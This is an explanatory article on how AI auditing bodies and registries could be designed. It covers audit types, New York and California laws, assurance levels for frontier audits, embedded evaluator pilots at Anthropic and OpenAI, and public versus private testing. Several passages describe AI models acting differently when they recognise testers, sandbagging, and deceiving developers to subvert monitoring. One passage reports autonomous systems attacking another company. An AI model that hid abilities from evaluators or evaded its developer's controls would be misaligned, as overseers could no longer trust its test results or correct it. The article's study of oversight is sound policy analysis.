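# Institutional designs for AI auditing bodies and registries of developers and their known failures

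## What are AI audit bodies and registries, and what problem are they meant to solve?

AI audit bodies are institutions that conduct outside checks on AI developers, set the criteria for those checks, or supervise the people who carry them out. Registries are the official lists that go with this work. Both have long histories in other industries. Outside accountants examine a listed company's books before investors rely on them, and independent laboratories test household goods for fire risk. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for private auditing under public supervision, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) judge that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food.

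Most of these institutions are new or not yet running. New York's law on advanced AI takes effect on January 1, 2027. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on AI auditing in September 2026, according to the trade publication CIO Dive. One requires the state to open a register of auditors by 2029.

### Who does the checking

Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, describe the customary division of audits into three types. In a first-party, or internal, audit, a company examines its own product. In a second-party audit, a customer or a firm the customer hires examines the product, usually to check whether the supplier has kept to the contract. For example, a city might test a facial recognition product for bias before its police use it. In a third-party audit, an independent organisation takes on the specific task of examining the product, usually under existing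 standards. Their examples are the US Food and Drug Administration, examining a medical AI tool before it reaches the market, and Business for Social Responsibility, a non-profit that Facebook hired to assess the human rights effects of its entry into Myanmar in 2018.

Not everyone would accept the Facebook example. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) classes a developer's contractors, including the big accountancy firms, as second-party auditors and keeps the third-party label for organisations that have no contract with the developer. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) likewise excludes anyone the audited organisation hired, but it includes regulators, journalists and non-profits. Raji and colleagues note that the work of journalists and academics is not conventionally treated as auditing, although they exposed many of the best-known failures.

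The disagreement behind these labels is about whether an auditor can be independent of the company that pays it. It helps to define a third-party auditor as one that is neither the developer nor the developer's customer and has no stake in the result. An auditor paid a flat fee can meet this definition, but one whose fee rises with a favorable verdict cannot. An auditor hoping to be rehired the next year is a borderline case.

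An audit also differs from an evaluation, which tests what a model can do or how it behaves, such as whether it can break into a computer network or how often it deceives its user. An audit checks a developer's claims, systems or practices against stated criteria and ends in a reported conclusion. The auditor may use evaluations as evidence, along with training records, board minutes and interviews with staff. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" more broadly, for any measurement of a model or of the organisation running it, and use "verification" for confirming a particular claim, such as how much computing power went into training. The narrow sense is useful because it separates a model's test results from its developer's conduct. A model may pass every test even though its developer guards the model's files badly. Following its own safety policy exactly may also not stop a developer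 from releasing a model that nobody tested for the danger that mattered.

### Six jobs

An auditor working alone may change little because, as Raji and colleagues point out, a company can ignore the audit's findings. A working system needs somebody to write standards, approve auditors, carry out audits, record the results, investigate suspected failures and enforce the rules. One institution could do all six jobs, but more often several share them, as in California's new law on AI auditors (text in CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026).

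| Job | Who does it under AB 1405 |
|---|---|
| Write standards | Mostly outside bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization; a state agency may add rules of professional conduct |
| Approve auditors | The Government Operations Agency, by registering them |
| Audit | Private auditors |
| Record | The agency lists the auditors and keeps complaints about them; auditors keep their own audit files |
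| Investigate | The agency, or the state accountancy board where the auditor is an accountant |
| Enforce | The agency can strike an auditor off; the Attorney General or another authority can act on a referral |

Investigation and enforcement under AB 1405 apply to auditors who break the rules, not to developers. The auditor gives its report to the company it audited, and the bill does not require anyone to publish the report or file it with the state.

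Auditing of US company accounts is more tightly organized. Private firms do the audits, while a single non-profit corporation, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, writes the auditing standards and registers, inspects, and disciplines the firms. Designers of such a system have to choose how far to divide these jobs. A body that both wrote standards and sold audits would profit from standards its clients could easily pass, while one that only wrote standards would depend on others to detect violations.

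### What developers know and outsiders do not

Outside checks on AI developers are meant to address a gap in knowledge. A developer knows how it tested a model, what it found and what it did about the results, but regulators, buyers and the public mostly know what the developer chose to publish. Brundage and colleagues observe that these publications rarely give the precise conditions of a test or reveal whether the company softened or withheld bad results. Outsiders with deeper access usually get it under a private contract, and the developer can influence when they work, what they look at and what they publish.

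Miles Brundage told Kahn (2026) that AI companies "kind of write their own rules," in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*. Brundage spent seven years at OpenAI and now runs AVERI, a non-profit that campaigns for audits but does not conduct them.

Developers who assess their own models can miss problems without meaning to, because people who have worked together for months may share the same blind spots and no developer can foresee every use of a general-purpose system. Their judgment of whether a model is safe enough can also be biased, because they earn money from releasing it. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early to meet a launch date. Raji and colleagues give older examples: Google dismissed researchers on its internal AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism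 of large language models, and Facebook reportedly suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation.

The gap causes harm even when every developer means well. A careful developer spends money on safety work, but a careless one can make similar claims about safety at almost no cost. A buyer who cannot tell them apart has no reason to pay more for the careful developer's model, a problem economists call adverse selection.

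Publishing everything would not solve the problem. Some details would help attackers bypass a model's safeguards, and developers already withhold parts of their analysis of chemical and biological threats for that reason. Other details are trade secrets. Some models may never be released, so tests of public products would not cover them. An auditor can address these difficulties by examining the confidential material and publishing a conclusion that others can use.

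The public must then trust the auditor, which raises the question of who checks the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that in established fields somebody audits the auditors. AI has had nothing comparable. The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade associations emphasized this gap when they opposed AB 1405. In a letter reproduced in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's legislative analysis *SB 813* (2026), they called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" and argued that professional standards and accountability matter perhaps even more than third-party status. The committee concluded instead that if the obstacle is the lack of rules on who may audit and by what standards, the state should supply them.

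### Two earlier outside checks

In the 1960s, American Airlines began booking flights with a computer program called SABRE, which travel agents later used to choose among several airlines. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig et al., 2014) recounts that agents and competitors noticed that the top result was often an American flight that was much longer and more expensive than the alternatives. The Civil Aeronautics Board and the Department of Justice opened antitrust investigations. The airline's president, Robert Crandall, then told Congress that preferential display of its own flights was "the competitive raison d'etre for having created the [SABRE] system", and regulation of the bias followed.

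The other case concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their likelihood of reoffending. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* explained that the tool's maker, Northpointe, did not disclose its calculations, so neither defendants nor the public could see what might be causing differences in scores. Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016), journalists at ProPublica, obtained the scores from a sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, instead of from the company. Their public-records request covered all 18,610 people whom the county had scored in 2013 and 2014. They narrowed the data to defendants awaiting trial, matched these people with court and jail records, and looked for new arrests within two years.

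ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* found that the algorithm's errors favoured white defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45 percent of black defendants and 23 percent of white defendants had received a medium or high risk score. Among those who did reoffend, 48 percent of white defendants and 28 percent of black defendants had received a low score. Yet a medium or high score was about equally predictive for both groups, since 63 percent of the black defendants and 59 percent of the white defendants who received one went on to reoffend. Whether COMPAS was biased therefore depends partly on which of these rates ought to be equal. An auditor cannot settle that by measurement, so someone has to write a standard that does.

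Outside checkers make mistakes too. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found an error in how ProPublica built its dataset, which put the two-year reoffending rate at 45.1 percent instead of 36.2 percent. Correcting it made little difference to the false positive and false negative rates, so the main disparity remained.

Neither of these was an audit in the strict sense. In both cases, outsiders could get the evidence without the company's help, because travel agents could read the screen and Florida's open-records law gave access to the sheriff's files. Much of the evidence about an advanced AI model is in the developer's own test logs and internal systems, where outsiders can't get it by being attentive customers or filing a records request.

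### Which developers, and which failures

A law that would open up that evidence has to specify whom it covers and what they must report. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* identifies developers by computing power and revenue. It defines a *foundation model* as a model with broad training data and general output that people can adapt to many distinct tasks. A *frontier model* is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning or other material modification. A *frontier developer* is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. A *large frontier developer* is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

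Brundage and colleagues would instead define the frontier by capability, because it bears more directly on risk than computing power does. They would include any general-purpose system no more than a year behind the best. Computing power is easier to measure, but a threshold based on it would miss a dangerous model that a developer had trained efficiently.

For failures, the New York statute relies on the notion of catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than fifty people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of several things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful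 human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user. A *critical safety incident* is then any of the following:

- unauthorised access to, modification of or removal of a frontier model's weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts), resulting in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury;
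- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Three of the four types of critical safety incident require actual harm, injury or death. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt, the theft would not by itself qualify. Deception of the developer is the only near miss on the list, and it counts only when it demonstrates increased catastrophic risk. Aviation regulators and engineers treat near misses as early warnings, and Brundage and colleagues want the AI field to do the same.

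### Three kinds of registry

The word "registry" can mean a list of developers, a list of auditors or a list of failures, and proposals do not always make clear which. A developer registry lists the companies that build AI and holds the information each must file. An auditor registry lists the auditors the state allows to conduct certain audits. A list of failures, often called an incident database, records harms, near misses or known defects.

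Once New York's law takes effect, a state office must publish the names of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements. The office will also receive reports of critical safety incidents, but the law exempts those reports from public-records requests. California has instead legislated for a list of auditors. An auditor's number will show that it has registered, and will appear beside a notice that registration is not an endorsement. A hospital or bank won't be able to use either list to find out what has gone wrong with a particular developer's models.

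## What would an auditor examine, and how much could its verdict show?

An auditor with access to a developer's internal files still has to decide what to examine. Brundage and colleagues propose auditing the whole company, not just the model, though they expect some parts of the proposal to take years to become practical. Brundage's co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which already assess AI models, so the proposal comes partly from people who would do the audits.

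### The company as well as the model

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to avoid "abstraction errors", in which someone examines one part correctly but draws a wrong conclusion about the whole. For example, an auditor might correctly find that a developer's best-known chatbot has sound safeguards, but the developer may also run unreleased research models, versions with looser safeguards for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. The finding would then show little about the company's riskiest system.

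The chatbot may also become more dangerous if the developer gives it a new tool or loosens a filter, even though the underlying model stays the same. A system built from safe parts may itself be unsafe. For example, a model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still contribute to harm when other software lets it take many steps over a long task. Thieves who copied a model's weights from a poorly guarded training computer could run it without the safeguards the auditor tested. At least two frontier developers have already lost research secrets to theft.

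In 2026, OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion, since it hopes to work as an embedded evaluator, meaning one based inside the developer. Still, a test just before release comes too late to prevent harm that a model does during development.

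Brundage and colleagues would have auditors examine computing hardware and governance as well as models and the software around them. Records of computing use might reveal a large unannounced training run. A company that could not account for its computing power might be hiding something or might not understand its own activities. Governance covers who can approve a release, how the company responds to incidents, and whether staff feel free to raise problems. Examining it also helps an auditor judge how far to trust the company's documents.

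The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, failures of information security, and harms that emerge from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence or encouragement of self-harm. According to the proposal's comparison, the California and New York laws on frontier AI leave out the last of these. The proposal does not cover slower changes to society, such as people losing skills they hand over to machines.

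### Access and renewal

At a minimum, an auditor needs to send the model large numbers of queries through a programming interface. Testers call this black-box access because they see only the model's inputs and outputs. To draw stronger conclusions, an auditor needs some view of the model's internal calculations (gray-box access) or full access to its weights (white-box access). Auditors also need versions of the model without safeguards, which show how much harm it could do if the safeguards failed. To audit the company itself, they need incident reports, internal risk assessments, decision logs, meeting notes and interviews with staff.

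The material an auditor examines could leak, so Brundage and colleagues borrow protections from company mergers, where a small team examines a rival's secrets in an isolated "clean room" and stays out of decisions that the secrets could influence. An AI auditor might work on the developer's premises or on a monitored laptop. The secure environment should also stop the developer from watching the tests, since a developer that learned the questions could train its model to pass them. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried out software that protects both sides' material during a test, but only on small systems that no customers used. If a developer refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues would have the auditor count the refusal against the developer, as financial auditors do.

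How often an audit needs renewing depends on how fast its subject changes. Governance and safety culture change slowly, so a deep review once or twice a year would be enough. A new release, a major training run or a serious incident would trigger a separate review. Under the proposal, automated monitoring would cover settings that a developer can alter at any moment, and would alert the auditor when a system departs from the version the auditor approved.

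Auditors would list the conditions each conclusion depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and the conclusion would lapse or go to review when those conditions changed. Accountants have thresholds for deciding when an error in the books matters, but AI auditors have not yet agreed how large a change should count, such as a small gain in a model's abilities. A strict rule could put a frequently updated product under constant review, while a lax one would leave certificates in force for systems that no longer exist.

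### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much confidence they justify, on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Auditors at the lower two levels look mainly for mistakes and carelessness. At the higher two they also try to detect deliberate deception, which takes more access, time and money.

**AAL-1, limited assurance**, covers one system. The auditor tests several versions of it, reads its chain of thought (the text in which it reasons before answering), and can switch some safety filters on and off. The auditor also reviews a limited set of company documents and interviews key staff. After three weeks, it might report that it had found no evidence that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. It could also spot obvious gaps between the company's policies and its paperwork. But because it takes most of what the company says on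 trust, it cannot rule out abilities that only a more skilled tester would find, unsafe practices that the documents conceal, or another system that the company didn't mention. The paper acknowledges that some other fields would not call this an audit.

**AAL-2, moderate assurance**, requires months of work and direct evidence. The auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests, examines training logs and past incidents, and interviews staff in several departments about how they make decisions in practice. It also reviews the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. The auditor could then report that the company's test results were genuine and that staff had followed the release procedure for a particular model. It could catch a company that published only its favourable results. It could still miss problems in the parts it didn't sample,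 and a company that set out to deceive it might succeed.

At **AAL-3, high assurance**, the auditor has access to the whole company for several years. It has white-box access to every model, can question anyone relevant and sees major decisions as the company makes them. It also tracks computing use closely enough to conclude that no undisclosed training run above an agreed size took place. Most concealment would fail, but a sophisticated fraud could still succeed if the company tampered with the monitoring equipment or several parties colluded. A very sceptical outsider would therefore still not rely on the result where the stakes were highest.

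**AAL-4, very high assurance**, is for that sceptic. Several audit teams work independently, inspect sites without warning and take hardware samples apart to look for tampering, while rewards encourage employees to report hidden computers. Its intended uses include checking compliance with an AI safety agreement between the United States and China. Even at this level, an auditor could not rule out an entirely new method of evasion or an undiscovered flaw in well-studied cryptography.

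| Level | Length | Rough cost | Feasibility, as the authors judged it in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already possible |
| AAL-2 | At least several months | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, given investment |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain; possibly early 2027 if major investment began soon |
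| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain; possibly late 2027 on the same condition |

The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It describes its cost figures as very uncertain. An auditor could expect to catch a lying developer only at AAL-3 or AAL-4. The paper considers AAL-3 very difficult at best with present methods and AAL-4 infeasible, and it calls for early trials of both.

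### Access in late 2026

When Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field in December 2025, most outside evaluators had the same access as an ordinary user. Their assessments were usually one-off and seldom looked at how a company managed its risks. In a pilot for the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought.

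In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators access close to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had begun to receive it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the company had given six METR staff equipment, office space and the use of internal tools. METR publishes its own risk assessments, which Anthropic cannot veto, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic can require redactions, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that these would cover security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, and that the company could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and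 Accenture, have less access and narrower rights to publish.

METR's first findings under high access came out on November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and AI use. METR accepted no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, although it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

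METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see where evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgment of it.

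The access still produced findings that outsiders could not have reached. METR had read the private version of a risk report that Anthropic published in August. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version said AI was speeding up the company's research "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just under two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This review comes close to an audit in the strict sense, because METR checked a developer's claim against the developer's own criterion and reported where it disagreed.

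OpenAI announced its programme on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each of the four assessors has a separate task. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes these tasks, drawing on the company's announcement and the assessors' statements.

| Assessor | Task | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models might covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; unreleased models, saved versions from partway through training, training data, flagged behaviour |
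| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), including failures that its own monitors may have missed | Saved versions of the model and records from that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | Six weeks; a handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety-case documents |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Model internals |

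The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Goodfire's findings, by contrast, are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some lessons. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work.

Some of the agreement's terms limit what the public can learn. Apollo can't publish anything based on conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a point, Apollo may say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement.

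Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists tighter restrictions. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides each request for more access. Transluce will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it is not allowed to publish results about such models. That leaves a large gap, because Apollo and METR are both concerned with what models do inside a company before release. Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and will report publicly which requests OpenAI refused. It accepts no payment from OpenAI and says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

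Critics have compared these terms with the September promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who lacks prior approval contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

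On the AAL scale, METR's work at Anthropic is closest to AAL-2. It lasted months and drew on interviews and internal data, but it focused on one question, while a full AAL-2 audit would look at company practices more broadly. Transluce's pilot is closer to AAL-1 in length and scope. Apollo's arrangement has the length and some of the technical access of AAL-2, but its conversations with staff are more restricted. AAL-3 would require that an outsider have the authority to examine whatever it chooses, and none of these arrangements grants that.

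### When the tests are unreliable

Better access is of limited use if the tests mislead. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Scientific American, September 2026) describes an experiment in which Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied who was asking. The effects were small on average, but when the person was an employee of an AI lab, the models tended to answer more cautiously and to reason at greater length and more critically. Older models sometimes revealed in their chain of thought that they had recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said that newer models no longer do this and that the field does not really know how to solve the problem.

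Reassuring test results are harder to interpret than alarming ones. If a model helps to plan a cyberattack during a test, the auditor has learned that it can. If it fails or refuses, it may lack the ability, the tester may have asked badly, or the model may have recognised the test. Deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, would look the same. Brundage and colleagues add more ordinary faults: a model may have seen the questions in training, or a test may measure something other than what its name suggests. They want auditors to keep their questions private and to plant marked data that would later show whether a developer had trained on the questions. Neither step stops a model from behaving differently when it suspects a test.

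Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors should sample a model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt doubted that sampling random interactions would be enough, because it does not let anyone anticipate problems. The samples of real use that Chiodo proposes can show what a model does now, but the warning Steinhardt wants about future models requires tests of situations that have not yet come up.

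Much of an audit, however, does not depend on how the model behaves when tested. Apollo Research points out that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model, such as whether the company monitors every internal use and how it responds to warning signs, as on the model itself. An auditor can check these from logs and interviews. It can test security by hiring specialists to try to break in, which is an established trade. Even if a model behaves well only when watched, an auditor can still find out, for example, that forty people have permission to copy its weights.

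This reply is good where the danger is theft or negligence, but weaker where a procedure relies on a test. An auditor can confirm that staff tested whether a model could help to build a biological weapon and acted on the result, but the test may have missed the ability. Financial auditors have had similar trouble, and Brundage and colleagues warn that attention to procedure can distract them from problems in the system as a whole. METR's experience at Anthropic also suggests that auditors with deep access still need judgment. Much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure what it meant.

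Chiodo argues that auditors need access to people above all, since a million documents can be as useless as none. But he also fears that embedded auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff will find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called embedding auditors "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Expertise is also scarce. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, because nobody else can check the work done in that role. METR had the equivalent of two and a half people at Anthropic.

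### Conditions for a useful assessment

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a non-profit that works on technology and civil rights, drew a similar lesson in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026). It said that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want are "notoriously difficult" to build, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most and cannot easily foresee how people will use a system. CDT therefore set conditions for the design of the whole assessment arrangement as well as for the quality of the tests.

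CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a poorly built system could overlook the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites New York City's 2021 law on audits of hiring software, whose scope appears to have been too narrow to change what employers did. To avoid these failures, whoever commissions an assessment has to base its scope on who might be hurt and how, and ensure that a favourable report does not shield a company from questions the assessor never asked.

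The arrangements of autumn 2026 meet the first condition better than the second. OpenAI's assessors are studying deception, loss of control and the monitoring of unreleased models, areas where failures could lead to very large harms. None of the four is assigned to find out whether a chatbot encourages self-harm or makes its users emotionally dependent, although Brundage and colleagues would include both in an audit.

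## Should governments do the auditing themselves?

In the embedded assessments of autumn 2026, each developer chose its own assessors and agreed with them on what to study. A public audit agency would take both decisions away from the developer, because it would act under a law instead of a contract. Officials with legal powers can demand records, question staff and fine a company that refuses, whereas Transluce can only report it if OpenAI refuses a request.

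Officials can also hold security clearances. To judge whether a model's answer would help someone build a nuclear weapon, a tester must know which details of weapon design matter, and governments keep those details secret. An agency funded by taxes, or by fees set in law, does not lose a client when it reaches an unwelcome conclusion.

The main doubt is whether a government agency could hire people able to do the work. Few people can examine a frontier model, AI companies pay them far more than a civil service can, and governments hire slowly. A June 2026 executive order directed the US federal personnel office to expand the ways it recruits cybersecurity specialists, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*.

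An agency also answers to politicians, who may want it to go easy on a national champion or hard on a company that has annoyed them. It can come to share the industry's views even if it takes no industry money, because its staff learn the subject from company engineers and may hope to work for those companies later. Economists call this regulatory capture.

### How other industries divide the work

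Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, looked for an answer in industries that already have compulsory audits. They compared nine cases, nearly all American:

- the certification of civil aircraft;
- the authorisation of radio devices;
- cybersecurity at nuclear plants, at government contractors and in the power grid;
- the annual reports of listed companies;
- the monitoring of risky financial products;
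- the approval of medical software;
- the audits of large online platforms in the EU.

One study divided each audit into three tasks, developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it, and recorded who did each. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three tasks. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government judges only the auditors.

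They derived a three-step method from these cases. An agency would first ask how critical an audit is, which depends on how uncertain the risk is, how badly it could hurt outsiders, how much it costs to check a company's claims, and how sensitive the information is. The higher these are, the more the auditor's independence matters compared with its speed or price. Cybersecurity at nuclear plants scores high on harm to outsiders and on sensitivity. Public bodies there judge the evidence, check the auditors, and share the job of collecting evidence with the plants' staff.

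The next step is to ask who has the staff, skills and access to do the audit, or could acquire them efficiently. This depends partly on the number of audits, since a regulator can examine a handful of nuclear operators itself but could not test every new radio device. The last step is to match the audit to one of four types of auditor: a public body, a private auditor appointed by a public body, a private auditor chosen by the company, or the company's own staff. An auditor has a reason to be thorough if its next appointment depends on the government, but a reason to be lenient if it depends on the company.

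Applied to advanced AI, the method gives a mixed answer.

| Type of check | Who should do it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Private auditors under public oversight | Other industries already have mature methods |
| Security | Private auditors under public oversight | Other industries already have mature methods |
| Model tests through an ordinary interface | Private auditors under public oversight | They need less sensitive information |
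| Tests with inside access to the model, for critical risks | A public body, with outside experts whom it appoints | The results are sensitive and the methods unsettled |

Stein and colleagues would have public bodies run the tests that require inside access, because a successful test may show how to misuse the model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon. These tests are also expensive, since testers have no standard procedure and must adapt their methods to each model. Few companies can afford to train the most advanced models, so an agency would have few of these audits to do. The audit team might include senior people from the developer, because officials alone may not understand the system well enough. As a rough first estimate, a large jurisdiction such as the US or the EU might need hundreds of staff.

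The evidence for this division is modest. Stein and colleagues found that public bodies do more where criticality and market concentration are high, but they did not measure whether the audits worked. Some of their measures are also crude. For example, they judged public concern about an industry's risks by counting news search results. The nine cases therefore show how governments have usually divided this work, and they are a guide to how it should be divided only if those governments divided it sensibly.

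The recommendation on security also fits poorly with the method. Stein and colleagues call security audits sensitive because they matter to national security, which should favour a public auditor under the first step of their method. Yet they assign these audits to private firms because the security auditing industry is mature. That is reasonable for an ordinary check of passwords and permissions, but less so for a report on how a foreign intelligence service could steal a model's weights.

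### Public testers and their powers

The main US tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in 2025. CAISI tests models by agreement with their developers and has no legal power to demand access. No statute establishes it, so an administration could shrink or close it without asking Congress.

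Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee approved a bill on June 25, 2026, to put the center into law and authorise its funding. The bill was introduced by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. The version published by the House Science Committee (2026) calls it the Center for AI Security and Innovation and gives the Secretary of Commerce 60 days after enactment to establish it.

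The UK AI Security Institute is in a similar legal position. It is a research body inside a government department and relies on developers' consent for access to unreleased models. It also publishes Inspect, free software for running tests, which Stein and colleagues cite as a way for a public body to help private evaluators develop.

The European Union has gone further. Its AI Act lets the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, enforce the rules for general-purpose models from August 2, 2026. The office can require a developer to hand over documents. If the documents do not settle whether the developer has complied, or if the office suspects a risk serious enough to affect the whole EU, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and the Commission can demand access to the source code. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce the risk,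 or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

CAISI and the UK institute lack these legal powers. But these are powers to investigate, and the Act does not require the office to approve a model before release. If a model were dangerous from its first day, the office would probably act only after customers had it.

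The American proposal closest to a fully government-run design is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal. It would require any developer above a threshold of computing power to submit its models to the Department of Energy for testing before selling them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The department already runs the US nuclear weapons laboratories, so it has scientists with security clearances and secure computers.

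### Early access under the June 2026 order

President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 sought government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, through a voluntary framework rather than a licensing law. Thirty days is enough for an assessment at AAL-1, the lowest assurance level, but not at AAL-2. The order also told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and two federal cybersecurity offices to set up a clearinghouse for finding and repairing software flaws. Akin Gump describes the clearinghouse as a voluntary collaboration with AI developers and operators of critical infrastructure.

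The order stated that it imposed no licensing requirement. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) concluded that the result works as a licensing system in practice. As of early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, The Information, November 2026).

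Other critics complain of too little government control. California Governor Newsom, a Democrat and frequent opponent of the president, said in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) that Trump "leaves AI regulation up to the companies themselves".

Both complaints are partly right. Under the order a developer can decline to take part, so an ordinary release may get no government test. But if officials become alarmed, they can use powers that Congress wrote for other purposes, and the company can't look up in advance what would alarm them. A formal licence would cover more models and be more predictable, with published criteria and a route of appeal.

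### The comparison with aviation

On June 10, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that governments have a formal power to block releases. He compared frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if designed or operated badly. He wanted regulation modelled on agencies like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft before they can carry passengers. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block ‘dangerous’* (2026) called the proposal far more aggressive than what most people had suggested.

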